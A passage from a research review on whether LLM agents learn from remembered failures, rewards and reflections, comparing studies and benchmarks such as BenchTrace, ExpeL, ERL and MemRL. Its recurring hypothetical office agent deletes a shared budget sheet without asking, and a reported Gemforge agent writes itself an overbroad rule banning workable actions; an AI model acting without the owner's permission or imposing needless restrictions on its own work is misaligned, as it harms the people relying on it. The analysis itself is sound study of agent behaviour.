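| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
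| Ten attempts, all rewards zero | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| True rewards and an instruction not to imitate failures | 2.4% | 2.3% |

Showing the model the worst attempt with its low score made it more than three times as likely to write that program. It did so 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent when it had no memory. The low score did reduce repeats, from 3.1 to 2.5 percent.

Kwon and colleagues also measured this pull on a finer scale, by comparing the probability of an attempt $\tau^*$ with and without that attempt in the memory $M$:

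$$\Delta = \log \pi(\tau^* \mid q, m, M) - \log \pi(\tau^* \mid q, m, M \setminus \{\tau^*\})$$

Here $q$ is the problem and $m$ the instructions. For the worst attempt without a reward, $\Delta$ averaged 0.416 per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely. Adding a true or flipped reward changed $\Delta$ by at most 0.058, or 14 percent of that average. An attempt's position in the memory had a much larger effect than its score. Moving the best attempt to the end raised its repeat rate from 3 percent to over 13 percent.

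On MBPP+, attempts with shuffled lines or an inserted syntax error led to about the same score as intact ones, while attempts at a different problem halved the score. The log seems to help mainly by showing what an answer to the current problem looks like.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Next task | Main models | Feedback | Control for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monea and colleagues | A new query | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | A sentence: right or wrong | Missing or inverted, but the attempts may differ too |
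| Song and colleagues | The same task again | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Numbers, often for each step | All zeros |
| Kwon and colleagues | The same task again | Qwen-3.5-9B | One number per attempt | Missing, random or flipped, with identical attempts in one test |

Monea's and Kwon's results differ largely because their tasks do. An old program can serve as a draft for the same problem whatever its score, but an old answer to a different bank query is useful only if its category was right, so feedback matters much more there. The form of the feedback probably matters too. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words from "failure" to "success", reversing the labels did hurt performance. Both studies also found that rewards work well for filtering memories. On the programming tasks, a memory of the highest-scoring attempts did better than one of the lowest-scoring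 attempts.

The conflict between Song and Kwon is harder to resolve. GPT-4.1 solved only 6 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles on a single attempt, so its prompt must have consisted mostly of failures, and copying them wouldn't have raised its success rate to 90 percent. However, it also had a score for each step, which showed where the mistake was, and that is already part of an explanation. GPT-4.1 may also be better at using scores than Qwen-3.5-9B. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models, and they acknowledge that other prompts might make models respond more strongly to reward. Running GPT-4.1 on the same puzzles with random scores would do much to resolve the conflict.

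Some evidence suggests that scores play a stronger role. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, showed five models eight scored answers and measured how much each answer's probability rose. On tasks based on GSM8K and the reading test DROP, the rank correlation between an answer's score and its rise in probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. Shuffling the scores brought the correlation close to zero, which they take as evidence that the scores themselves cause the effect.

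That conclusion holds if they correlated the rise with each answer's original score. If they used the shuffled scores, a correlation near zero would suggest the opposite, since a model that follows the displayed numbers should follow shuffled ones too. Their prompts also listed answers from lowest to highest score, and Kwon and colleagues found that a good answer gains a lot from coming last. The two studies may be compatible in any case, because a correlation measures how consistently scores and probabilities move together, and it can be high even when the scores change the probabilities very little.

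### A penalty on record

Suppose the office agent's log contains the entry "deleted the budget sheet without asking: −10 points". The entry gives the model a reason not to delete the next file, but it also gives it an example of deleting one. In Kwon's experiment, the example had a stronger effect than the reason. A model can therefore respond slightly to a recorded penalty and still be more likely to repeat the act than if it had no memory of it. Showing that an agent's memory of punishment deters it requires comparing the agent with one that has no record of the act. Comparing it with an agent whose record omits only the penalty would make the memory look more effective than it is.

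All of these rewards measured success at a task, whereas the penalties in NormGym are for breaking a rule. An agent might be more likely to imitate a remembered action that was sanctioned, because the action may still have achieved its goal. The deletion did free up space, so apart from the ten points, the log describes a job that went well.

Filtering is also less useful against sanctions. Dropping failed attempts worked for Monea and colleagues because correct answers took their place. If the office agent's program drops the record of the penalised deletion, the agent loses both the bad example and the warning, and deletes files as often as it did before the penalty. To improve, it would need a record of a better action, such as asking the owner.

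### Why reflections are a separate case

A reflection can supply that better act by stating what the agent should do, such as "Ask the owner first". A model that imitates its context would then imitate the right behaviour. Reflections also usually leave out the full record of the failed attempt, which the model tends to copy.

Kwon and colleagues excluded reflections from their main claims but ran a small comparison. When the prompt contained only a written reflection, about 12 percent of Qwen's programs matched one of the ten earlier attempts, compared with 30 percent when it contained the scored attempts and 16 percent with no memory. The drop below 16 percent may come from having any other text in the prompt rather than from avoiding earlier attempts, since attempts at an unrelated problem lowered the rate almost as much, to 13 percent. On ScienceWorld, the reflecting agent did about as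 well as the agent with true rewards.

In Song's result, an agent given scores without an explanation beat Reflexion by 90 to 44 percent. This doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation either, because the agent with scores also had its complete attempts to work from.

In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) showed seven models eight solved maths problems, each with a wrong answer next to the correct one, and varied only whether they included an explanation of the mistake. On average, the models did better without the explanations. Llama 3 70B, for instance, solved 43.9 percent of a set of competition problems when its examples contained only correct answers, 48.4 percent when they also contained wrong answers, and 48.1 percent when explanations were added as well. The weaker Command R did best on GSM8K with correct answers alone,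 at 63.1 percent, and worst with wrong answers and explanations, at 56.7 percent.

An explanation is thus sometimes unnecessary, at least when the model can compare a mistake with its correction. But a penalised agent usually has no correction. The office agent has a record that it lost ten points for deleting the sheet, but it can't infer from the number whether it should have asked the owner, made a backup or chosen another file. Whichever alternative it writes in its reflection is a guess and may be wrong.

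## BenchTrace: measuring whether a known mistake is avoided

BenchTrace, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether agents use what they remember by checking whether they repeat a known mistake. Success on a retry isn't enough to show this, because an agent can succeed after writing a mistaken reflection or fail again after writing a correct one. BenchTrace gives an agent the record of a failure, then unrelated trials, and then a situation where the same kind of failure could happen again.

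### What a score leaves out

Most experiments on agents with reflective memories measure only how well the agent does its task. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, for instance, had agents play the same text adventure several times in a row and measured

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{K} R(e)}{K \cdot R_{\max}}$$

where $R(e)$ is the score in trial $e$, $K$ is the number of trials and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score in one trial. A result of 1 would mean a perfect game every time. The adventures come from Jericho, a collection of games in which the player types commands and reads what happens.

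He and colleagues describe an agent in one of these games, *Detective*, that keeps typing GO WEST although the game responds "You can't go that way." If the agent writes a reflection about this mistake and stops making it, its score may stay the same, because the next points could be many correct moves away. If it keeps walking into the wall but happens to pick up a valuable object in another room, its score rises even though it has learned nothing about the wall. If it never returns to the room with the wall, the trial doesn't show whether it would repeat the mistake.

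### One test case

BenchTrace deals with the last problem by choosing the situation for the agent. It distinguishes a failure mode (a recurring way of going wrong) from a failure instance (one occurrence of it at particular steps of a particular trial). Repeating a command that the game has already rejected is a failure mode, which the developers call feedback blindness. Typing GO WEST at steps 12 to 15 of one game of *Detective* would be an instance of it. A test case for this instance would run as follows.

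1. The agent's memory system receives the complete record of that game. Reflexion would write a critique of it, while other systems might store the record itself.
2. The memory system processes a number of unrelated trials, so the lesson about the wall is now one entry among several.
3. BenchTrace restarts a recorded game just before a point where the player went wrong, for example at step 11 of the original game, and the agent plays on from there.
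4. A program compares the game's replies with those from the recorded failure. If "You can't go that way" comes back, the agent has failed the test. If it doesn't, the agent has avoided the failure.

The failure avoidance rate, or FAR, is the percentage of test cases in which the agent avoids the target failure.

One matching reply is weak evidence that an agent has repeated a strategy failure, such as walking in circles. The program therefore checks every stretch of the new game that is as long as the original failure. If that failure lasted four steps, the agent fails when any four consecutive steps reproduce at least half of the original replies.

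These rules sometimes produce wrong labels. The developers intend them to catch the same wrong action in the same place, but games reuse stock replies, so an agent that walked into a different wall could get the same sentence. To check the rules, a human annotator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently judged 180 test cases. They agreed on 132, and the program's label matched theirs in 81.8 percent of those. It matched more often on operation failures, which are wrong individual actions (88.6 percent), than on strategy failures (74.2 percent). These figures exclude the 48 cases on which the judges disagreed, so the program's accuracy on all cases may be lower. If the program mislabelled 18.2 percent of both repeated and avoided mistakes, a true difference of 10 points between two systems would be measured as about 6.

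*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for agents in simulated physical environments, defines a repeated mistake more strictly. Its error recurrence rate counts a failed interaction as repeated only if the agent performs the same action on the same object, such as reopening a drawer it already knows to be unusable. Opening another drawer of the same type does not count. This makes false alarms less likely, but the metric can't detect when an agent fails to apply a lesson to similar drawers.

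BenchTrace covers that wider range by varying how closely the test resembles the recorded failure. The test may come from the same trial, from the same subtask in another trial, or from a different subtask. The first is a repeat test, and the other two are transfer tests. BenchTrace also sets the distance between lesson and test to 1, 5 or 10, with more unrelated trials in between at greater distances.

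### Where the failures come from

The dataset contains 1,821 annotated trials from six tasks: Jericho, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, BabyAI (following instructions in a simple grid world), shopping for product bundles on the web, and planning a trip for a group. Several models and memory systems produced the trials, some with human guidance, so the dataset covers a far wider range of failures than one agent would run into. In Jericho, Qwen3-32B with EvoTest met 886 failure instances, while the dataset has 1,785. In ALFWorld, it met 239, while the dataset has 1,011.

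Because the trials have mixed origins, the failure in an agent's memory is often one that another model made. BenchTrace therefore mixes direct and vicarious experience. The tested model may also have been unlikely to make the mistake even without the memory, so the comparison with a memory-free agent is essential.

All of the failures are task failures. A game may reject a command or kill the player, but nobody imposes a sanction.

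### Avoidance with and without a memory

The developers compared ReAct with six systems that have a memory. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) copies similar past trials into the context. Reflexion adds its written critiques, and AutoSkill turns experience into reusable skills. In EvoTest, a second agent reads each trial's transcript and revises the player's whole set-up, including its prompt, its memory, the rules for consulting that memory, and settings such as the model's randomness.

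The remaining two systems are more selective about what they keep or retrieve. ReMem, introduced in *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent choose at each point between thinking, acting and refining its memory. Refining means picking out useful experiences, deleting unhelpful ones and reorganising the rest. MemRL, introduced in the paper of the same name (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), learns from the results of earlier trials which memories are worth retrieving, rather than going by similarity alone.

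The table gives the failure avoidance rates with Qwen3-32B, in percent.

| System | Jericho | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | Web shopping | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no memory) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| RAG | 29.0 | 14.0 | 40.5 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 37.1 |
| Reflexion | 31.9 | 16.1 | 24.5 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 35.9 |
| AutoSkill | 30.8 | 17.1 | 30.0 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 35.9 |
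| MemRL | 31.8 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 32.3 |
| ReMem | 43.1 | 27.4 | 14.6 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 39.5 |
| EvoTest | 38.1 | 21.3 | 27.6 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 37.1 |

Reflexion hardly changed how often the agent avoided a known failure. Its avoidance rate was 1.8 points higher than ReAct's in Jericho and 0.7 points higher in ALFWorld. It did clearly better only in ScienceWorld, and it did worse in web shopping. Most of these differences are too small to be informative, given the scoring errors. ReMem and MemRL nearly doubled the avoidance rate in ALFWorld, and ReMem raised it by 13 points in Jericho. EvoTest was the only system that beat ReAct on all six tasks.

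A stronger model didn't help Reflexion. The developers could afford to run GPT-4.1 on only two tasks, Jericho and ALFWorld. With it, Reflexion avoided slightly fewer failures than ReAct on both (30.0 against 31.3 percent in Jericho, and 16.5 against 18.5 percent in ALFWorld). MemRL reached 35.8 percent in ALFWorld, but ReMem's large advantage in Jericho disappeared.

An agent fails a test case whether it makes the mistake once or ten times, so the developers also counted repetitions. With Qwen3-32B in Jericho, ReAct reproduced the target failure 3.31 times per test case on average and Reflexion 1.89 times. The reflections may therefore have helped the agent give up sooner on something that wasn't working, even though they rarely stopped it from trying. In ALFWorld with GPT-4.1, however, Reflexion repeated the failure more often than ReAct, 0.46 times compared with 0.28.

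Task scores did not closely follow avoidance rates. In Jericho, all seven systems with Qwen3-32B scored between 23.0 and 25.0 percent, while their avoidance rates ranged from 29.0 to 43.1. BenchTrace argues that avoiding a known failure is a real improvement even when the score stays flat, because in a hard game one avoided mistake seldom leads to more points. In BabyAI, ReMem won 33.5 percent of its games and ReAct only 4.9 percent, yet ReMem had the lowest avoidance rate of any system on that task.

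Both models date from the spring of 2025, and newer ones may make better use of their notes. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on 20 new text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. Over repeated games, Opus 5 averaged 36.6 without a memory, 48.8 with Reflexion and 48.2 with the complete record of earlier games. Kimi K3 averaged 31.9, 40.4 and 48.0 in the same three conditions.

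The gains are large, but Li and colleagues measured scores, not whether agents avoided known mistakes. A memory can also help more in their games, because a model can't have learned the rules beforehand. Reflexion records successful actions in these games as well as failed ones, so some of the gain may come from repeating what worked.

### Does a correct diagnosis help?

BenchTrace also examines whether models understand the failures they read about. It asks three questions about a recorded trial.

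- Detection: could the agent have done better?
- Localisation: at which steps did it go wrong?
- Diagnosis: what was the mistake in a given range of steps?

An answer to the localisation question counts as correct if the number of steps it shares with the true range, divided by the number of steps in either range, is at least 0.6. If the true range is steps 12 to 15, an answer of 12 to 17 passes with 4/6, or 0.67, and an answer of 10 to 17 fails with 4/8, or 0.5. Another language model judges the diagnosis against the annotated one.

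Both models got the detection question wrong on only 6 percent of the trials, but each answered all three questions correctly on fewer than 30 percent. Their most common error was a wrong diagnosis. Even the two language models that drafted the annotations often disagreed about the failure mode, especially in Jericho and BabyAI, and a human expert had to settle conflicts over the main failures.

The developers then compared these answers with what the agent did in the test. They pooled the operation failures from all six tasks.

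| Answers about the recorded failure | Cases | Avoided if correct | Avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection correct | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Detection and localisation correct | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| All three correct | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

Agents avoided the failure 11 percentage points more often after a fully correct answer. They avoided it less often when they had identified only where the mistake happened. The 745 correctly localised cases include the 363 with a correct diagnosis, so the avoidance rate in the other 382 must have been about 21 percent. The developers suggest that an agent that finds the right steps but misreads them has nothing useful to act on and may mislead itself.

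That explanation is plausible, but the numbers show only an association, which could also arise because some failures are easier both to diagnose and to avoid. Without any memory, ReAct avoided 51.2 percent of the target failures in ScienceWorld and 15.4 percent in ALFWorld. If a large share of the correct diagnoses came from ScienceWorld, they would coincide with high avoidance even if no agent used them. The same could happen within a single task, where an obvious blunder such as walking into a wall is easy to diagnose and avoid. A convincing test would take the same failures and give some agents a correct diagnosis and others a wrong one.

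*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. Its agents learned only from failed trials and received no grades or correct answers, so they had to work out what had gone wrong. Because models often invent a cause, Zhao and colleagues checked the agents' notes by hand. They then compared agents given all the notes, only the correct notes, or no notes on the same tasks. The experiment covered five combinations of model, memory system and task, three of them with GPT-5.6 Sol.

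In all five combinations, keeping only the correct notes modestly improved the success rate on the tasks the agents had originally failed. On held-out tasks, agents with correct notes did no better than agents without notes in four of the five. Removing false lessons therefore seems to help, but mainly with the original task. Zhao and colleagues found that even correct notes stayed tied to the specific steps and conditions of the trial they came from. They measured success rather than avoidance, so an agent might still have avoided some old mistakes on the new tasks and failed for other reasons.

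### Forgetting

BenchTrace concludes that agents forget early lessons as unrelated trials accumulate, based on results from Jericho with Qwen3-32B. These are the avoidance rates, in percent, when the test came from the same trial as the lesson.

| System | Distance 1 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no memory) | 23.3 | 32.1 | 8.3 |
| Reflexion | 26.7 | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| EvoTest | 48.1 | 40.9 | 16.7 |
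| ReMem | 37.0 | 35.7 | 36.4 |

EvoTest's rate falls by almost two thirds, while ReMem's stays level. The developers' explanation, which fits how the two systems work, is that ReMem tidies its memory, while EvoTest has to find the relevant lesson in a growing collection.

But ReAct's rate also falls, from 23.3 to 8.3 percent, and ReAct has no lesson to forget. The tests at distance 10 were probably harder, or the difference is due to chance. Reflexion's lower rate at distance 10 is not good evidence of forgetting, because its lead over ReAct grew from 3.4 to 8.4 points. EvoTest's lead, however, shrank from 24.8 to 8.4 points.

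The number of cases also seems to be very small. All the rates in the last column fit samples of about a dozen. For example, 8.3 percent matches one success in 12, and 36.4 percent matches four in 11. If the samples are that small, three more avoided failures would put ReAct nearly level with ReMem.

An agent can also repeat a mistake it seemed to have fixed because it never really learned the lesson. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) follows 185 past mistakes through three further encounters with the same task. When an ordinary agent got the task right at the first encounter, it did so again at the second in 52.4 percent of cases and at all three in 42.9 percent. Many of its apparent repairs were therefore lucky retries. With a method called Self-Direction, in which the agent repairs its mistake and keeps the lesson, these figures rose to 76.9 and 67.3 percent. Success at all three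 encounters is better evidence of a lasting effect than a single successful retry, although about a third of the repairs still didn't last.

### Tests further from the original failure

The next table compares the three degrees of proximity at distance 1, again for Jericho with Qwen3-32B. The first three numeric columns are avoidance rates, and the last is the task score.

| System | Same trial: avoided | Same subtask: avoided | Different subtask: avoided | Different subtask: score |
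|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no memory) | 23.3% | 44.4% | 26.7% | 23.9 |
| RAG | 30.8% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 23.0 |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 33.3% | 28.6% | 20.1 |
| AutoSkill | 25.9% | 29.2% | 46.2% | 17.6 |
| MemRL | 32.1% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 21.8 |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 57.1% | 40.7% | 21.8 |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 21.0 |

On a different subtask, all six systems with a memory scored below ReAct, though five of them avoided the target failure more often than ReAct did. AutoSkill had both the highest avoidance rate and the lowest score. Apparently, remembering a failure can change what an agent does in a new situation and still make its overall performance worse. The developers call this negative transfer and attribute it to agents applying old lessons too rigidly.

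They print two reflections on the same part of *Detective* that show what such a lesson looks like. One gives directions for that game, such as going north from the Chief's office and staying out of the restaurant, where the player dies. The other advises the agent to examine any object it receives, avoid exits that led to death before, and stop repeating actions that achieve nothing. Only the second has much chance of helping in another part of the game, and the first could send the agent the wrong way. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming agents, which make false assumptions about a new task when their memories resemble it only on the surface.

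The score differences are less reliable than they look, because all six comparisons use the same ReAct result. If ReAct scored high by chance in that one set of tests, memory would appear to hurt every other system. At distance 5 most of the gaps were smaller, and at distance 10 the systems scored about the same as ReAct or slightly better. The developers suggest that more varied experience makes an agent less rigid. The avoidance rates are also uncertain, and in the same-subtask tests ReAct beat four of the six systems, including Reflexion by 11 points.

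An example of rigid avoidance comes from *Gemforge*, one of the games that Li and colleagues designed, in which the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent running EvoTest with Opus 5 added a rule to its own prompt against that combination and many others, including one that would have worked. The agent would get full credit for this rule under a failure avoidance rate, because it would never repeat the original mistake.

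## ExpeL and later systems: rules carried to new tasks

A reflection on a single failure is often too specific to help elsewhere, like directions for one part of *Detective*. Some systems therefore turn these reflections into general rules and give them to the agent on tasks it has never attempted. If the agent then does better, its experience has helped it beyond the original task, but not necessarily by teaching it what to avoid.

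### From one critique to a general rule

*METAREFLECTION* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a rule can become more general. After a GPT-4 agent failed some HotpotQA questions, a model turned the agent's reflections into an instruction to include a person's profession when searching for that person. A later reflection recommended adding details such as the release date when searching for a film. The model could then either add a separate rule about films or merge the two into a single rule to include descriptive keywords when searching for any entity.

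The merged rule also covers cities and companies, but it no longer mentions professions or release dates. Gupta and colleagues warn that such a rule may be too vague for a weaker model to apply, even to people. Their program therefore tests each new set of instructions on the current batch of tasks and a few others, and returns to the old set if the new one does worse.

### How ExpeL builds its rules

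*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns from successes as well as failures. In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 performed the tasks and GPT-4 wrote the rules.

1. Gathering: the agent attempts each training task, with up to three retries using Reflexion. The program stores every trajectory, failed or successful.
2. Comparing: GPT-4 reads a failed and a successful trajectory from the same task and looks for what made the difference. It also looks for good practices in groups of successes from different tasks.
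3. Editing and voting: after each comparison, GPT-4 may make up to four changes to the list of rules. It can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with 2 points, an edit or upvote adds a point, and a downvote removes one. The program deletes any rule that reaches zero.
4. Applying: on a new task the agent gets one attempt. Its prompt contains the whole list of rules, plus successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks.

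One of the resulting ALFWorld rules is to consider an item's typical use, since a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. Suppose GPT-4 first compared two trials, one in which the agent ran out of steps opening drawers and one in which it found the pan on a burner. GPT-4 adds the rule "look for pans on stove burners" with a score of 2. After a second pair of trials, about a bar of soap next to a sink, it edits the rule to cover other items and their uses, which raises the score to 3. If a pan then turns up in a drawer, GPT-4 may downvote the rule to 2, and two more downvotes would delete it.

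Zhao and colleagues include a test in which this rule may have helped. An agent without the rule searched countertops, cabinets and drawers for a pan and failed. The ExpeL agent started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one.

### The 2023 results

The researchers built the rules from one half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Agent | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
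|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28% | 40% |
| Rules only | 36% | 50% |
| Retrieved successes only | 31% | 55% |
| ExpeL (rules and successes) | 39% | 59% |

With one attempt per task, ExpeL did about as well as Reflexion after three retries (40 percent on HotpotQA and 54 percent on ALFWorld). Rules helped more on HotpotQA, where the agent needs general advice about searching, while past successes helped more on ALFWorld, where it can copy a sequence of actions. Both helped about equally on WebShop. ExpeL lowered the scores of some 2026 models, so these gains may not apply to current agents.

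The agent's HotpotQA score dropped from 39 to 29 percent, barely above ReAct's, when GPT-4 also read the agent's own reflections on failed trials while writing the rules. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations. The useful lessons seem to have come from comparing trajectories, which requires at least one success.

ExpeL also applies the HotpotQA rules to FEVER, a dataset of claims that the agent has to mark as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. GPT-4 first rewrote the rules as a paragraph for the new task, using a few worked FEVER examples. With this paragraph, the agent got 70 percent right, compared with 63 percent for ReAct. When GPT-4 rewrote the rules without the examples, the agent got 65 percent.

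The transfer therefore needed a person to choose a related task and supply examples, and a stronger model to adapt the rules. The experiment also had no control in which GPT-4 wrote advice from the FEVER examples alone, so some of the gain may not have come from HotpotQA. Both tasks used the same Wikipedia search tool, and the final paragraph of advice is mostly about searching, such as making the query precise, trying synonyms and breaking the claim into parts.

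### Facts, procedures and warnings

That paragraph helped an agent search, but it contained hardly anything about what to avoid. A memory can raise an agent's score in at least three ways, and the office agent's notes might contain an example of each:

- a fact about the environment: "The largest files are in the video folder."
- a procedure that worked: "Empty the temporary folder first, then compress old videos."
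- a warning from a failure: "Deleting a shared file without asking cost ten points. Don't do it again."

Only the warning is about avoidance. The procedure may also keep the agent away from the budget sheet, but only because the agent is compressing videos instead. If there are no videos to compress, nothing in the procedure discourages the agent from deleting the sheet.

ExpeL combines facts, procedures and warnings. The rule about pans is largely a fact, the retrieved successes are procedures, and a WebShop rule against repeating a search after an unsuccessful choice of product is a warning. But none of the 13 rules printed for HotpotQA is a prohibition. For comparison, the researchers wrote their own list of ten rules, at least five of which are prohibitions, such as not reusing an earlier query. The agent scored 32 percent with this list and 39 percent with GPT-4's. The lists differ in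 too many other ways for this to show that prohibitions work less well.

Zhao and colleagues tested rules separately from retrieved successes, but did not test warnings separately from other rules. An experimenter could do so by taking a set of failures and giving some agents only the prohibition drawn from each, others only the better procedure, and others only the relevant facts. Counting how often each group repeated the mistakes, as BenchTrace does, would show what the warning contributes.

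### Rules from failures against rules from successes

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment so far. Its system, ERL, needs only one attempt at each task and doesn't need to pair a failure with a success on the same task. After an attempt, the agent learns whether it succeeded and writes a short analysis and a guideline on what to do and when. Before a new task, GPT-5.2 reads the task description and picks the 20 most relevant notes for the agent, which runs on GPT-5-mini.

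They tested ERL on Gaia2, which simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Gaia2 is divided into "universes" that have the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments. The agent collected notes on 244 tasks in eight universes, and the researchers tested it on 76 tasks in two others. The agent therefore couldn't succeed by remembering someone's email address, although facts about how the apps work still applied. The table shows success rates over three runs, and the overall figure is the average of the two types of task.

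| Notes in the prompt | Execution tasks | Search tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| Raw trajectories | 41.7% | 51.2% | 46.4% |
| ExpeL | 45.8% | 56.0% | 50.9% |
| ERL, failures and successes | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |
| ERL, failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| ERL, successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% |

Notes from failures outperformed notes from successes by 9 points overall, entirely because of the search tasks. Allard and colleagues suggest that notes from failures help agents rule out poor search strategies, and that notes from successes give them sequences of actions to repeat. The evidence for the benefit of repeating actions is thin, since notes from successes led by only 2.1 points on execution tasks, a difference of three successful attempts out of 144. On search tasks, notes from failures had a much larger lead, with about 57 successful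 attempts out of 84 compared with 40, but those attempts covered only 28 different tasks.

ERL mostly made the agent more consistent. The proportion of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 percentage points on execution tasks and 10.6 on search tasks, while the proportion it solved at least once rose less. Notes that prevented occasional slips on tasks the agent could already do would produce this pattern, but so would notes that gave it a reliable procedure.

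A note drawn from a failure may give instructions rather than a warning. In one printed example, an agent tried to send an email using the attendees' names instead of their addresses. Its note contains a fact (the email tool rejects names) and a four-step procedure for finding and checking addresses. The notes are generated by a prompt for a rule that prevents "this class of error", and such a rule will usually include what to do instead. The comparison therefore isolates where the lesson came from, but not whether it works as a warning.

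In another example, an agent applied a lesson to a different kind of task. It had once failed to reschedule an event because it created a new one and left the original in the calendar. Its note recommended deleting the original after creating the replacement. Later, a user asked it to delete certain wine tastings and schedule other events in their place. The agent cited the "safe reschedule" procedure and deleted each tasting after adding its replacement. The agent clearly used the note, but it might well have deleted the tastings without it, since the user had explicitly asked for that.

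ERL also depends on reliable feedback. When the agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded, it was right only 70 percent of the time, and its overall success rate fell from 56.1 to 51.2 percent.

In another version, the agent could read its notes while it was still gathering experience. It did better on those first tasks but worse on the test, where it scored 50.7 percent overall. Allard and colleagues think that an agent guided by its notes makes fewer basic mistakes and therefore records fewer of the lessons that a new task is likely to require.

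### Repeated searches for new materials

All of these tasks end in a clear success or failure. In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian studied a search with no such end point. They used *MADE* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well a system finds new materials when it can use each test result to choose the next candidate. A ReAct agent with reflections ran eight campaigns in each of 30 chemical systems (sets of elements that can combine into different compounds).

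Reflection increased the number of new stable materials per campaign by 4.6 with Qwen3-30B-Instruct and by 6.5 with Qwen3.5-122B. The yield also rose from one campaign to the next, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that the memory caused the gain. But eight campaigns in the same chemical system are closer to retries than to a test on unfamiliar chemistry. If every campaign starts from the same list of known materials, the agent could also raise its count by proposing its earlier finds again.

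With reflection, the agents also explored less widely and concentrated on families of compounds already close to stable. The notes therefore seem to have worked largely by recording where to look, which is a fact about the environment. Tan and colleagues warn that this narrowing could backfire where promising compounds are more scattered, a case they did not test. They also found that the acting model sometimes didn't follow its reflections. The study doesn't separate warnings from other lessons.

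### Learning which memories are useful

MemRL, which nearly doubled the failure avoidance rate in BenchTrace's ALFWorld test, changes how an agent selects its memories. Each memory has a utility score $Q$, which starts at zero. Whenever the agent uses the memory, the program updates the score according to the reward $r$:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.3. If a success counts as 1, the value of a memory that the agent uses in two successful trials rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.51.

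For a new task, the program first collects the memories whose original tasks resemble the new one closely enough. It then ranks these candidates by

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot \text{similarity} + \lambda\cdot Q$$

with both quantities on a common scale and $\lambda = 0.5$. A memory from a similar task can therefore lose its place if it seldom leads to success.

Zhang and colleagues froze the memory after training and tested it on new tasks. In ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini solved 83.6 percent of 140 tasks without a memory, 95.0 percent when it retrieved memories by similarity alone, and 97.9 percent with MemRL. MemRL's gain over similarity retrieval amounts to four tasks. All 140 were new instances of task types the agent had already practised, so they were similar to its earlier experience. On a set of programming tasks, MemRL raised GPT-4o's success rate only from 48.5 to 50.8 percent.

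The MemRL paper also compares the system with a version that could learn only from earlier attempts at the same task, much as in Reflexion. Over ten rounds, access to memories from other tasks raised the share of operating-system tasks that the agent solved at least once from 71.4 to 80.4 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many academic fields, this access made almost no difference (60.6 against 61.0 percent). The exam's questions have little in common, so a lesson from one rarely helps with another.

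On the same exam, Qwen3-235B scored 15.0 percent by itself and 53.1 percent with a memory that Gemini-3-pro had built on that exam. Qwen could therefore reuse solutions to the questions it was answering. The improvement shows that one model can use another's notes, but not that it can learn from another's mistakes.

About 12 percent of the memories in MemRL's highest utility range came from failed trials. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some failures contain reusable lessons, which is likely. But the agent usually reads several memories at once, and the program credits all of them with the result, a problem the researchers acknowledge. A failure memory can therefore score high because it appeared next to a good procedure, and no experiment tested the failure memories alone.

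Utility scores could also lead an agent to discard warnings about penalties. If the reward measures only how much space the office agent frees, a note that makes it wait for a file owner's permission will often be followed by a low reward. The note's utility score would fall, and the agent would gradually stop retrieving the one note that keeps it from breaking the rule. The reward would have to include the ten-point penalty to prevent this.

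### Lessons that stay in storage

A stored lesson can't affect a new situation unless the agent retrieves it. MemRL first filters memories by similarity alone, which excludes any memory that isn't similar enough, however high its utility score. If no memory passes, the model acts without any. The note about the budget sheet could easily be excluded when the agent is tidying the calendar, because that task isn't much like freeing up disk space.

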